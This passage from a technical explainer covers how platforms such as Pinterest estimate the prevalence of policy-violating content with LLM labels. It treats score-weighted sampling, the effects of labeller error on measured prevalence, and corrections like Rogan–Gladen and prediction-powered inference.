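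The cancellation holds only on average, so any actual sample will differ somewhat. One extra draw of the garden adds as much to the denominator as 40 draws of the explicit photo. A ratio of two estimates is also slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

### How much weight to give the score

A higher exponent γ finds more violations but makes the values of C/p more unequal. Dobi and colleagues track this inequality with the *effective sample size*:

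ESS = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ², where aᵢ = Cᵢ / pᵢ

If all the aᵢ are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of labels. The 1,000 draws in the example have an effective sample size of about 311, mainly because the garden carries so much weight each time it is drawn.

To test different exponents, Dobi and colleagues simulated a population of 300,000 items with a true prevalence of 0.482%. Most items had ten impressions or fewer, but a few had very many. Scores averaged 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for harmless ones. For each exponent, they drew 10,000 items, repeated the draw 500 times, and measured the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of the estimates.

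| Exponent γ | Violating share of the sample | Effective sample size per label | Interval width (γ = 1 is 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (impressions only) | about 0.5% | 1.00 | about 1.85 |
| 1 (impressions × score) | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20% | about 0.01 | 2.9 |

Full score weighting narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with no score weighting. To get the same precision by sampling on impressions alone, Pinterest would need about 34,000 labels instead of 10,000. Precision improved even though the effective sample size fell from 10,000 to about 4,300. The formula for effective sample size ignores labels, but when violations are rare, precision depends mostly on how many of them the sample contains. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of violating items.

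Sampling with an exponent of 4 found ten times as many violations as sampling with an exponent of 1, but gave a much worse estimate. With an exponent of 4, an item scoring 0.1 is about 4,000 times less likely to be sampled than an item scoring 0.8 with the same impressions. If it is sampled, it adds about 4,000 times as much to the denominator per impression, so a few harmless items can change the estimate substantially. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations. Results were near their best for exponents between 1 and 2.

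A platform can avoid part of this problem because it knows its total impressions from its logs and doesn't need to estimate them. Xu and colleagues use the logged total as the estimator's denominator, so harmless items enter the estimate only through that known total. For this estimator, under the simulation's settings, the standard variance formula predicts an interval less than half as wide at exponent 4 as at exponent 1. The formula is a reasonable guide here, since it predicts that the original estimator's interval narrows by about 47% from exponent 0 to exponent 1, close to the simulated 46%.

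A real platform would be unwise to rely on that improvement. In the simulation, violating items almost never had low scores, but real classifiers miss some violations, and enforcement removes many of those they catch. A single low-scoring violation with a tiny chance of being drawn could then make up most of the numerator. Liu suggests drawing part of the sample, between 10% and 50%, by views alone. With 10%, no item can count for more than ten times what it would in a sample drawn entirely by views.

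Liu also shows that, when the total is known, the best weight is an item's views multiplied by the square root of its probability of violating the policy. A raw score is not a probability, so this doesn't mean Pinterest should use an exponent of one-half. In the simulation, an item scoring 0.5 has only about a 0.5% chance of violating the policy, while one scoring 0.8 has about a 72% chance. If both items had the same number of views, Liu's rule would make the second about 12 times as likely as the first to enter the sample, and an exponent of 1 would make it only 1.6 times as likely.

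### Results in production

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, score weighting raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by impressions alone. Precision improves by smaller factors. If all the violating items counted equally, six times as many would narrow the interval by about 59%, and 11.4 times as many by about 70%, but unequal weights reduce the gain. YouTube's gains with human reviewers were smaller. Liu reports more than three times as many violating videos and an interval more than 30% narrower.

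The useful number for day-to-day monitoring is the *minimum detectable change*, the smallest change that a test is likely to detect. Dobi and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and to detect a real change of that size 80% of the time.

| Policy area | Labels a day | Minimum detectable change, relative to average prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
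| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

A 6% relative increase would raise prevalence from 0.100% to 0.106%. Pinterest compares seven-day averages to reduce random variation. If daily errors are independent, the minimum detectable relative change between two separate weeks is about 0.76 × h/θ, where h is half the width of the daily 95% interval and θ is prevalence. Dobi and colleagues call this a best case, because errors on nearby days are often correlated, and they check it against past variation. When a weekly shift exceeds the minimum, the system alerts an on-call employee.

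Area C has the smallest detectable change despite having the fewest labels, so its violations are probably fairly common. Under the weekly formula, a minimum detectable change of 5% implies a daily interval of about ±6.5% of prevalence. That takes roughly 900 violating items a day, or 9% of the sample, and more if the items are weighted unequally. If score weighting raised the violating share 6 to 11 times in Area C as it did elsewhere, underlying prevalence would be about 1%. A platform should not expect the same sensitivity from 10,000 labels for a harm as rare as nudity on Facebook.

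Pinterest also uses the same sample to break prevalence down by country, by the part of the app where users saw the content, or by the content's age. It stores each sampled item's impressions in every segment. To estimate prevalence in one country, it replaces C in the estimator with the item's impressions there and keeps the original draw probability. This requires no new labels, but small segments have wider intervals because few of the sampled violations reached them.

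### Stale scores

Classifiers, like LLM labellers, can become less accurate over time. This should make the estimate less precise without shifting it, because the draw probability cancels out. Dobi and colleagues tested this by making the simulated scores worse at separating violating items from harmless ones, while leaving the items and their impressions unchanged.

| Scores | Average score, violating / harmless | Violating share of the sample | Interval width | Bias, relative to true prevalence |
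|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.9% | 1.00 | −0.2% |
| Moderately stale | 0.57 / 0.23 | 1.2% | 1.27 | 0.0% |
| Severely stale | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.8% | 1.63 | +0.2% |

The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 27% with moderately stale scores and by 63% with severely stale ones. The interval with severely stale scores was still about 12% narrower than with no scores. The effective sample size did not reflect the loss of precision, since it stayed at 43% of the labels with moderately stale scores and rose to 49% with severely stale ones.

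The protection depends on every item having some chance of selection and on Pinterest using the same probabilities in the calculation as in the draw. Liu describes how a platform could accidentally break the first condition. If it sets its sampling rates from past results and has never found a violation among low-scoring items, it may stop sampling them and miss any violations there. When Pinterest replaces the model that supplies the scores, it computes prevalence with both the old and new versions and checks that the two estimates agree within sampling error.

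### What the confidence interval covers

For each sampled item, Dobi and colleagues compute the residual

rᵢ = Cᵢ(Yᵢ − θ̂) / pᵢ

and estimate the variance of θ̂ from how much these residuals vary:

Var(θ̂) ≈ Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² / (m(m − 1)X̂²)

Here m is the number of draws, r̄ is the average residual and X̂ is the average of Cᵢ/pᵢ. The published interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. In principle, these intervals would contain the quantity being estimated on about 95% of days.

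When violations are rare, the intervals may contain the value they estimate less often. In an example by Liu with 1,000 labels, some samples included no violations from the low-risk group, and in those samples the standard error was 40% too small on average. In a larger simulation resembling YouTube's data, intervals of this type performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Liu got better results with the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary observations to each score group. Pinterest's data may behave better than Liu's simulation, but two of its three published configurations use fewer than 100,000 labels a day.

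The interval also does not account for any bias from refusals and other missing labels. Liu shows that if the chance of a missing label depends only on an item's score, a platform can remove this bias by estimating the violating share separately in each score range and weighting each estimate by that range's known share of views. This correction does not remove the bias if violating items are more likely to lack a label than harmless items with the same score.

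Even a perfectly calculated interval covers only *sampling error*, the variation that comes from labelling some items and not others. *Label error* comes from the labels themselves, and it would remain if the LLM labelled every item on the platform. Suppose the LLM wrongly flags the swimsuit in the five-item example. The estimator now gives

θ̂ = (1,000,000 + 500,000 + 500,000) / 10,000,000 = 20%

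and a million draws would produce a very narrow interval around 20%, when the true prevalence is 15%. The estimate that Xu and colleagues call unbiased is therefore unbiased only for the share of impressions the LLM would flag if it labelled everything.

Survey statisticians faced the same limitation with human respondents. Early sampling theory largely ignored measurement error, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, and Hansen, Hurwitz and others turned to it in the 1950s, after settling the basic theory of sampling. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas sampling error contributes less to daily fluctuations than changes in the mix of topics and inconsistent decisions on ambiguous items. Where inconsistent decisions are the main problem, they recommend revising the prompt and having people check selected labels instead of buying more LLM labels.

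## How label errors change the measured prevalence

The effect of label errors on measured prevalence depends on the LLM's recall, its false positive rate and how common the violations are, so the same LLM can overestimate the prevalence of a rare harm and underestimate that of a common one.

### The misclassification equation

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 impressions in a day and 1,000 of them go to violating items, so the true prevalence is 0.1%. The LLM has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the violating impressions and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones, for a total of 1,899. Measured prevalence is therefore 0.19%, and slightly more than half of the flagged impressions are harmless.

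If θ is the true prevalence and M the measured prevalence, the general formula is

M = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term, rθ, is the share of all impressions that are violating and correctly flagged by the LLM. The second, f(1 − θ), is the share that are harmless but wrongly flagged. For a rare harm, 1 − θ is close to 1, so the second term is approximately f. The equation holds for any labeller that sorts items into two classes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relationship for LLMs that judge whether other models' answers are correct.

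The table applies the same labeller, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, to three levels of true prevalence.

| True prevalence | Violations caught | False positives | Measured prevalence | Relative error | Harmless share of flagged impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.090% | 0.100% | 0.190% | +90% | 53% |
| 1% | 0.900% | 0.099% | 0.999% | −0.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 4.500% | 0.095% | 4.595% | −8% | 2% |

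### The crossing point

Subtracting θ from both sides of the equation gives the error:

M − θ = f − (1 − r + f)θ

The error is zero when

θ = f / (1 − r + f)

For this labeller, the violating impressions it misses equal the harmless ones it flags when true prevalence is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. The LLM overstates prevalence below this point and understates it above. If 1% of a million impressions are violating, the LLM misses 1,000 of the 10,000 violating impressions and wrongly flags 990 harmless ones. The total is almost exactly right, but about a tenth of the flagged impressions are of permitted content, which matters to anyone studying them to learn what violations users see.

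Each labeller has its own crossing point. For the raters in Resnick and colleagues' example, with r = 0.7 and f = 0.1, it is 25%. The true prevalence was 50%, above that point, so the raters underestimated it, reporting 40%. If the false positive rate of the LLM in the table were reduced to 0.01%, its crossing point would fall to about 0.1%.

A single platform can have segments on both sides of the crossing point. If a category makes up 3% of impressions in one country and 0.3% in another, the prevalence measured from the LLM's labels would be about 2.8% and 0.37%. The tenfold difference would appear to be 7.6-fold, even if the LLM had the same error rates in both countries.

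Measured prevalence can be far too low when faults are common and the labeller misses most of them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, the check caught two of the nine recurring faults that human reviewers confirmed. They estimate that when such a check reports any faults, the true rate is about three to six times the reported one. In another batch, the check flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects. The LLM's written comments often mentioned such problems, but the software did not use its quality judgments in the final verdict, so recall depends on the whole labelling system as well as on the model.

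### Why false positives dominate for rare harms

Dividing the error by θ gives the relative error:

(M − θ) / θ = f/θ − (1 − r + f)

Lower recall reduces the estimate by a fixed proportion, which cannot exceed 100%, but the term f/θ grows without limit as the true prevalence θ falls. With the labeller in the table, the relative error is +90% at a true prevalence of 0.1% and +990% at 0.01%.

Dobi and colleagues plot this relationship for labellers with recalls of 0.9 and 0.5. At every level of prevalence, the lower recall shifts the relative error down by 40 percentage points. A measured prevalence close to the true one is weak evidence that the labels are good. For example, when f and true prevalence are both 0.1%, the labeller with a recall of 0.5 reports 0.15%, which is closer to the truth than the other's 0.19%, but it misses five times as many violations, and two-thirds of what it flags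 is harmless.

False positives also set a minimum for the measured prevalence, which would still be 0.1% if the platform removed every violation. If true prevalence halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured figure would fall by only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%. Relative differences between the arms of an experiment shrink similarly.

The floor also means that a published figure limits how high the false positive rate behind it can be. Meta's uncorrected labels put nudity at 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views, so its labellers can have wrongly flagged no more than about 0.08% of harmless views. But half that rate, or one harmless view in 2,500, would account for about half of the reported nudity. It would also account for about a fifth of the 0.20–0.21% that Meta reported for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Meta does not publish its labellers' error rates, so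 the one-in-2,500 rate is only an illustration.

Labelling more items would not remove the bias. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the LLM's labels give 0.19% on average, a simple random sample of 5,000 impressions would typically produce a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.31%, which includes the true prevalence. With 100,000 impressions, the interval would narrow to about 0.16% to 0.22% and exclude it.

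Asking the same LLM about each item several times has a similar limitation. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays, with at least three attempts per essay. Averaging the attempts made a model's grades more consistent but not more accurate.

### Error rates weighted by impressions

The equation needs the share of harmless *impressions* that the LLM wrongly flags, which can differ greatly from the share of harmless *items*. If fⱼ is the chance that the LLM flags harmless item j, and Cⱼ is the item's number of impressions, the rate that matters is

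f̄ = Σ Cⱼfⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where both sums run over harmless items. The corresponding recall, r̄, is the same average of the LLM's chance of catching each violating item, taken over the violating items.

Suppose the platform with 1,000,000 daily impressions has 9,990 harmless items, which average 100 views each. The LLM wrongly flags ten of them, including a swimsuit photo. On Monday all ten have 100 views. On Tuesday the swimsuit photo spreads and gets 5,000 views, while other harmless items get 4,900 fewer in total.

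| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items wrongly flagged | 10 of 9,990 | 10 of 9,990 |
| Views of those items | 1,000 | 5,900 |
| False positive rate by item | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| False positive rate by impression | 0.10% | 0.59% |
| Violating views caught | 900 | 900 |
| Measured prevalence | 0.19% | 0.68% |

The LLM makes the same ten mistakes on both days, and true prevalence stays at 0.1%, but the metric more than triples. A single item would seldom receive 0.5% of all views on a large platform, but a whole genre might, and an LLM that misjudges one swimsuit photo is likely to misjudge others like it. Conversely, a widely viewed violation that the LLM misses lowers r̄.

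Items that an LLM finds difficult may get more views than average. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, observed that engagement rises as content approaches the line of what a platform allows. If recommendation software shows engaging posts to more people, borderline items will receive a disproportionate share of views, and f̄ will exceed the rate per item. Dobi and colleagues allow for this possibility but publish no figures showing whether it happens at Pinterest. They estimate the error rates from a sample of live traffic because a gold set that counts every item equally could not reveal the effect.

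### When a change in labelling looks like a trend

A constant error rate distorts the level of measured prevalence, and a change in the error rate can also create a trend when true prevalence hasn't changed. Suppose true prevalence stays at 0.1% while a new version of the LLM raises f from 0.10% to 0.15%. Measured prevalence then goes from 0.19% to 0.24%, a rise of 26%. With the old version, the same rise would have required true prevalence to increase by more than half.

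Much smaller changes could set off an alert. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the minimum detectable change is 6% of average prevalence. If the metric were 0.19%, the LLM flagging one more harmless view in about every 9,000 would move it by that much.

In Tian and colleagues' adult-content benchmark, changing only the prompt changed the share of the gold set that GPT-5 flagged by 21 percentage points. With the "min FPR" prompt, GPT-5 flagged 6 points less than a single reviewer did, and with the balanced prompt it flagged 15 points more than the reviewer. The gap between prompts would be much smaller on live traffic.

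*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on randomly chosen posts, using prompts with increasingly detailed versions of a policy. About 95% of the verdicts stayed the same across all versions, so the paper reasonably describes the models as largely consistent. However, between 1% and 2% of posts went from flagged to unflagged when the prompt included the reasons for the rules, and stayed unflagged in the more detailed versions. For a harm with a true prevalence of 0.1%, a change in 1% of all verdicts would be ten times the prevalence the platform is trying to measure.

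In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, the older and newer models differed in how harshly they graded in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that changed models midway could have mistaken the largest shift for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Agreement with human graders was a poor guide to how high a model's grades were, since models that agreed about equally well with people differed by as much as 219 points on average. Essay grading is a different task from moderation, but a labeller can likewise rank posts sensibly and still set the threshold for harmful content too high or too low.

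Fixing the model version reduces this risk, though perhaps not completely. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A large effect found in May was absent from all eight repetitions in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update by the provider, but it is a single case, and a change in the software that runs the model might also explain it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found undocumented changes over time in what models would answer, but could not rule out random variation as the cause.

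Pinterest runs two checks to help separate such changes from changes in the content. It periodically retests the same model and prompt on an old, fixed version of the gold set, where any change in performance must come from the labelling system. It also tests the LLM on items newly added to the gold set. If performance drops only on the new items, the more likely cause is that content has changed in ways the LLM handles badly.

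Metrics based on human labels have the same problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that nudity on Instagram had appeared to increase because measurement had improved, and that actual views had not increased. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported increases in nudity and in violent and graphic content on both Facebook and Instagram, and in bullying on Facebook. It attributed these increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow. The rise in Instagram nudity from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% came in the next report, so labelling changes had affected three reports in a row.

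We can't tell from the published figures which error rate changed. If reviewers made almost no false positives, recall would have had to rise by about half, for instance from 0.6 to 0.9, to explain that last increase. Reviewers could instead have started wrongly flagging an additional one in about 2,900 harmless views. Meta describes the training as an improvement, which favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

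A new policy changes θ itself, because it changes which items count as violations. When YouTube launched its metric, it warned that the figure might rise temporarily after a policy update, while its systems learned to catch the newly forbidden content. The figure could rise this way even if users' feeds hadn't changed.

To see what a new policy changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the existing gold set under the new rules and count how many items change category. Pinterest also relabels past samples from time to time so that figures from before and after a change use the same definition. This relabelling does not imply that the earlier labels were wrong, because the old and new rules can both be valid.

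### Why Pinterest distrusts sudden rises

Dobi and colleagues treat unusual increases as suspect until someone has checked them. In the example with a true prevalence of 0.1%, a complete loss of recall could lower the metric by only 0.09 percentage points, but an increase in false positives could raise it far more.

When an alert fires, Pinterest reruns the labelling on the same sampled items. It also sends the flagged items that most influence the estimate to specialists, and accepts the movement as real only after they have reviewed them. Specialists separately review items with many impressions that the LLM flags on several consecutive days, and decide whether each one reveals an ambiguity in the policy, a new kind of abuse or a mistake by the LLM. If the labelling was at fault, Pinterest re-estimates r and f, corrects the figure and revises the estimates for the affected days.

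Running the labelling again can reveal a technical fault or an inconsistent model, but not a consistent misreading of the policy, because the LLM would repeat the mistake. The specialists' review is therefore the more important step.

A fall in measured prevalence needs the same scrutiny as a rise. With true prevalence unchanged, the metric would drop by 26% if a new prompt cut f from 0.10% to 0.05%, and by 16% if users found new ways to disguise violations and recall fell from 0.9 to 0.6. A platform that investigated only rises would tend to correct spurious increases but leave spurious decreases in its record.

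### Does it matter if the false positives are borderline?

Dobi and colleagues partly defend an inflated prevalence figure at Pinterest by arguing that the metric "still tracks degraded user experience", because the company's specialists usually find that the LLM's false positives are close to the policy line. They do not say what proportion of the false positives is borderline, but the argument is plausible, since a nudity metric inflated by suggestive photos is more useful to a safety team than one inflated by unrelated images.

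Evidence is mixed on whether borderline content makes users' experience worse. Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The second hid posts and comments that a classifier scored as highly toxic, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%. They found no significant effect on how often people visited or how much they read or posted. Users may still have had a better experience without the offensive posts, since people sometimes engage with content they later say they dislike. Asking users directly would test Pinterest's argument better than counting their visits.

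Even if users dislike borderline content, the argument does not justify reporting 0.19% as the share of views that broke the rules when the true share is 0.1%. It also does not make the trend reliable. If views of swimwear that the LLM mistakes for nudity rose by 50% in summer, the metric would rise by 26% even with no additional violations.

A team could also be rewarded for cutting the metric from 0.19% to 0.09% by hiding all the permitted photos that the LLM mislabels, while leaving every real violation up.

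## Checking the labels against experts and correcting the estimate

To correct a prevalence figure, a platform needs values for recall and the false positive rate, and the LLM's labels alone can't supply them. A measured prevalence of 0.19% could result from a true prevalence of 0.10% if the LLM has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It could also result from a true prevalence of 0.21% with the same recall and no false positives, or from no violations at all if the LLM wrongly flags 0.19% of views. Repeating the question with other prompts or models doesn't show which is correct, according to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), because their errors are likely to be related. Limits on the error rates would narrow the range. If the platform knew only that recall was at least 80% and the false positive rate at most 0.1%, true prevalence could be anywhere from 0.09%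 to 0.24%.

Economists who use LLMs to measure things in text have the same problem. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, conclude that economists need to combine the LLM's outputs with other data to get valid estimates. For this, Pinterest uses human judgments from the gold set and from a *validation sample*, a random part of each day's labelled items that people also label.

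### Building the gold set

Pinterest takes candidates for the gold set from user reports and from its prevalence samples. Software turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and assigns it to one of 256 visual clusters. Tian and colleagues define the gold set's coverage as the share of clusters that contain at least one gold-set item, so a set with items in 192 clusters would have 75% coverage.

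Specialists can label only a few candidates, so Pinterest gives priority to those least like the items already in its gold set. A model estimates from each candidate's embedding how likely it is to belong to the existing set, and Pinterest picks those with a low probability. The specialists label them and settle any disagreements. Pinterest then publishes the result as a new version, which it never alters, and automatically retests its human and machine labellers on it.

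Pinterest requires a minimum standard on the gold set and also compares the LLM's prevalence estimate with one from a majority vote of three human reviewers. It launches the metric only if the difference is within its tolerance for that policy. This comparison tests the figure Pinterest will publish, but the LLM could pass by making the same mistakes as the reviewers.

The choice of standard matters too. Tian and colleagues give the example of requiring a prompt's *informedness*, which is recall minus the false positive rate, to be 5% higher than a non-expert reviewer's. That would be a poor test for a rare harm because it gives the two rates equal weight. A prompt that raised recall by 10 percentage points and the false positive rate by 1 point would gain 9 points of informedness. On live traffic with a true prevalence of 0.1%, the same changes would add 0.01 points to measured prevalence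 through extra true positives and about 1 point through extra false positives.

Pinterest keeps testing the LLM after launch, using a frozen version of the gold set to find system faults and newly added items to find content drift. Because Pinterest chose the new items for being unlike the old ones, the LLM may do worse on them even if live content hasn't changed. Human reviewers' results on the same items would help, because if they also did worse, the new items might be harder.

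### Why the gold set can't supply the live error rates

About half the items in Pinterest's adult-content gold set are violations, and many of the rest are difficult cases. Suppose that on live traffic, borderline photos receive 0.3% of harmless views and the LLM wrongly flags 30% of them. It wrongly flags only 0.01% of the other harmless views. The live false positive rate is then

0.003 × 30% + 0.997 × 0.01% = 0.10%

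If half the harmless items in the gold set are borderline, the LLM will wrongly flag about 15% of the set's harmless items. A platform that used 15% as the false-positive rate on live content would attribute far more than its entire measured prevalence to false flags.

The same difficult cases make the gold set good at detecting changes in the LLM's labelling. If the LLM began to flag 45% of borderline photos instead of 30%, the live false positive rate would rise from 0.10% to about 0.145%, and it would take tens of thousands of checks to notice the difference. In a gold set with 400 harmless items, half of them borderline, false positives would rise from 60 to 90.

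For the live rates, Pinterest uses the validation sample. It selects these items with the same weighted method as the rest of the day's sample, so it must also weight the results. Dobi and colleagues divide each item's impressions by its draw probability, which gives

f̂ = Σ (Cᵢ/pᵢ) over harmless items the LLM flagged / Σ (Cᵢ/pᵢ) over all harmless items

and they estimate recall in the same way from the violating items. In the earlier five-item example, where the LLM wrongly flagged the swimsuit, half of the draws of harmless items were of the swimsuit. An unweighted count would put the false positive rate at 50%, but the weighted formula gives 5.9%, the swimsuit's true share of harmless impressions.

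### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have a disease from how many test positive. It starts from the misclassification equation, which we can rewrite as

M = f + (r − f)θ

Subtracting f and dividing by r − f gives the corrected prevalence:

θ = (M − f) / (r − f)

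The subtraction removes the false positives, and the division makes up for the violations that the LLM missed. For a measured prevalence of 0.19%, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, the result is

θ = (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.10%

In the five-item example, the correction turns the measured 20% back into the true 15%. It also recovers the true size of changes in prevalence. When true prevalence halved from 0.10% to 0.05%, the measured figure fell by only 24%, but the corrected figure would fall by half.

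Companies have begun to use the same correction for LLM labels outside moderation. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026), by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, recommends it for estimating how common something is in a large set of records. The paper argues that human checks can correct the totals computed from an LLM's labels, as well as show how accurate the LLM is.

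The correction depends on accurate values of r and f. If the validation sample put f at 0.15% when it was really 0.10%, the corrected figure would fall from 0.10% to 0.04%. An error in recall matters much less. Using a recall of 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected figure only to 0.11%.

Dobi and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected estimate as

Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(M) + θ² Var(r̂) + (1 − θ)² Var(f̂)] / (r − f)²

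The three terms in the brackets come from sampling error in measured prevalence, uncertainty about recall, and uncertainty about the false positive rate f. For a rare harm, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about f usually dominates.

### How many labels the correction needs

With a false positive rate f of 0.1%, people would have to check about 1,000 harmless views to find one that the LLM had wrongly flagged. The relative standard error of f is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of such mistakes in the sample. The table applies this to the example with a true prevalence of 0.10%. It assumes that people check randomly chosen views, and its last column includes only the uncertainty from f.

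| Harmless views checked | Expected false positives | Relative standard error of f | 95% range of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 71% | below 0 to 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.03% to 0.17% |
| 25,000 | 25 | 20% | 0.06% to 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

With 2,000 checks, the platform has about a one-in-seven chance of finding no false positives, and the correction would then raise its prevalence estimate from 0.19% to 0.21%. It has about the same chance of finding four or more, which would make the corrected estimate negative.

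A small-sample adjustment doesn't solve the problem. Before building their confidence interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each group of items, harmless and violating. This works well in their simulations, where false positives are common. But with two real errors in 2,000 checks, one imaginary error raises the estimate of f by half. The interval for true prevalence would then run from zero to about 0.23%, even with unlimited LLM labels.

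Estimating recall takes far fewer checks. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for dividing a fixed budget between harmless and violating items, which for this example gives about 53 harmless views for every violating one. Dobi and colleagues likewise base the size of their validation samples on the number of harmless items.

Having one professional reviewer check each of 25,000 views would cost about $16,000 at Levi and colleagues' rate of about 65 cents a video. Images would probably be cheaper, but taking a majority vote of three reviewers would triple the cost. A platform could check 500 views a day and pool the results, but reaching 25,000 would take 50 days, and the false positive rate might change in that time.

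A better option is to check more of the items that the LLM flagged. In a random sample of 10,500 views, the LLM would flag only about 20, and these are the only ones that can be false positives. Suppose people instead check 500 flagged views and 10,000 cleared ones. If they find that 47.4% of the flagged views are violating, as in the running example, the confirmed violations make up

0.19% × 47.4% = 0.09%

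of all views. The cleared views should contain about one missed violation per 10,000, which adds 0.01%, for a total of 0.10%. The standard error is about 0.011 percentage points, compared with 0.036 if the platform applies Rogan–Gladen to 10,500 random views. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed violations, because they are so rare among cleared views.

Pinterest's method probably achieves some of this already, because the validation sample favours items with high classifier scores, which the LLM is more likely to flag. The table's figures are therefore a guide to the size of the problem, but may overstate what Pinterest needs.

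### When Pinterest applies the correction

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the LLM and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric can detect. In the running example, f is more than half of measured prevalence, so they would apply the correction.

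When f is small, leaving the figure uncorrected is reasonable, because the correction would remove a small bias but add a lot of uncertainty. But it is hard to know that f is small. For a measured prevalence of 0.19%, the threshold is 0.019%, or one false positive in about 5,300 harmless views. If people checked 2,000 random harmless views and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that f was below about 0.15%. To show with the same confidence that f was below the threshold, they would need about 16,000 checks without a mistake.

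A false positive rate below the threshold can still distort measured prevalence if it changes. If f doubled from 0.015% to 0.030%, measured prevalence would rise by about 8%, more than the 5.0–6.5% minimum detectable changes in Pinterest's three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues' second condition is meant to detect such a change, but the validation sample would have to be large enough to do so.

### Prediction-powered inference

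Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, corrects the estimate without calculating recall or the false positive rate. It takes the LLM's prevalence for the full sample and adds the average difference between the human and LLM labels in the validation sample:

θ̂ = M + average of (human label − LLM label)

Each label is 1 for violating and 0 for harmless. A false positive adds −1 to the sum, a missed violation adds +1, and an item on which the labels agree adds 0.

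Suppose specialists check 25,000 random views. They find 27 violations, and the LLM flags 50 views, of which 24 are violating. The LLM has therefore missed 3 violations and produced 26 false positives. The average difference is

(3 − 26) / 25,000 = −0.092 percentage points

and adding it to 0.190% gives a corrected prevalence of 0.098%.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the specialists' own figure and adjusts it using the LLM:

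θ̂ = H + λ(M − L)

H is the share of the validation sample that the specialists call violating, here 0.108%, and L is the share that the LLM flags, 0.200%. The LLM flagged slightly more of the validation sample than of the full sample, which suggests that the validation sample contains slightly more violations by chance. The tuning factor λ sets how much to adjust for this. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 leaves out the LLM's labels. The best value is about 0.48, roughly the share of the LLM's flags that are correct, and it gives a prevalence estimate of 0.103%.

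Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the LLM is perfect, and that the tuned version has the lowest possible variance with these data. The table applies each method to the validation sample above. Its last column uses Chen and colleagues' formulas with a true prevalence of 0.1%, r = 0.9, f = 0.1% and unlimited LLM labels.

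| Method | Corrected prevalence in the example | Random views to check for a 20% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' labels alone | 0.108% | about 25,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.097% | about 34,000 |
| PPI | 0.098% | about 27,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.103% | about 14,000 |

For a harm this rare, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both less precise than using the specialists' labels alone, because the LLM's false positives add more uncertainty than its extra labels remove. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than specialists' labels alone. To meet it, the LLM in this example would need a false positive rate below about 0.07%. None of the seven LLMs they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI responses is better, was accurate enough to meet the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

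This comparison applies to a one-time estimate of prevalence. Specialists can't label 25,000 views every day, so a platform would still need the LLM for daily trends.

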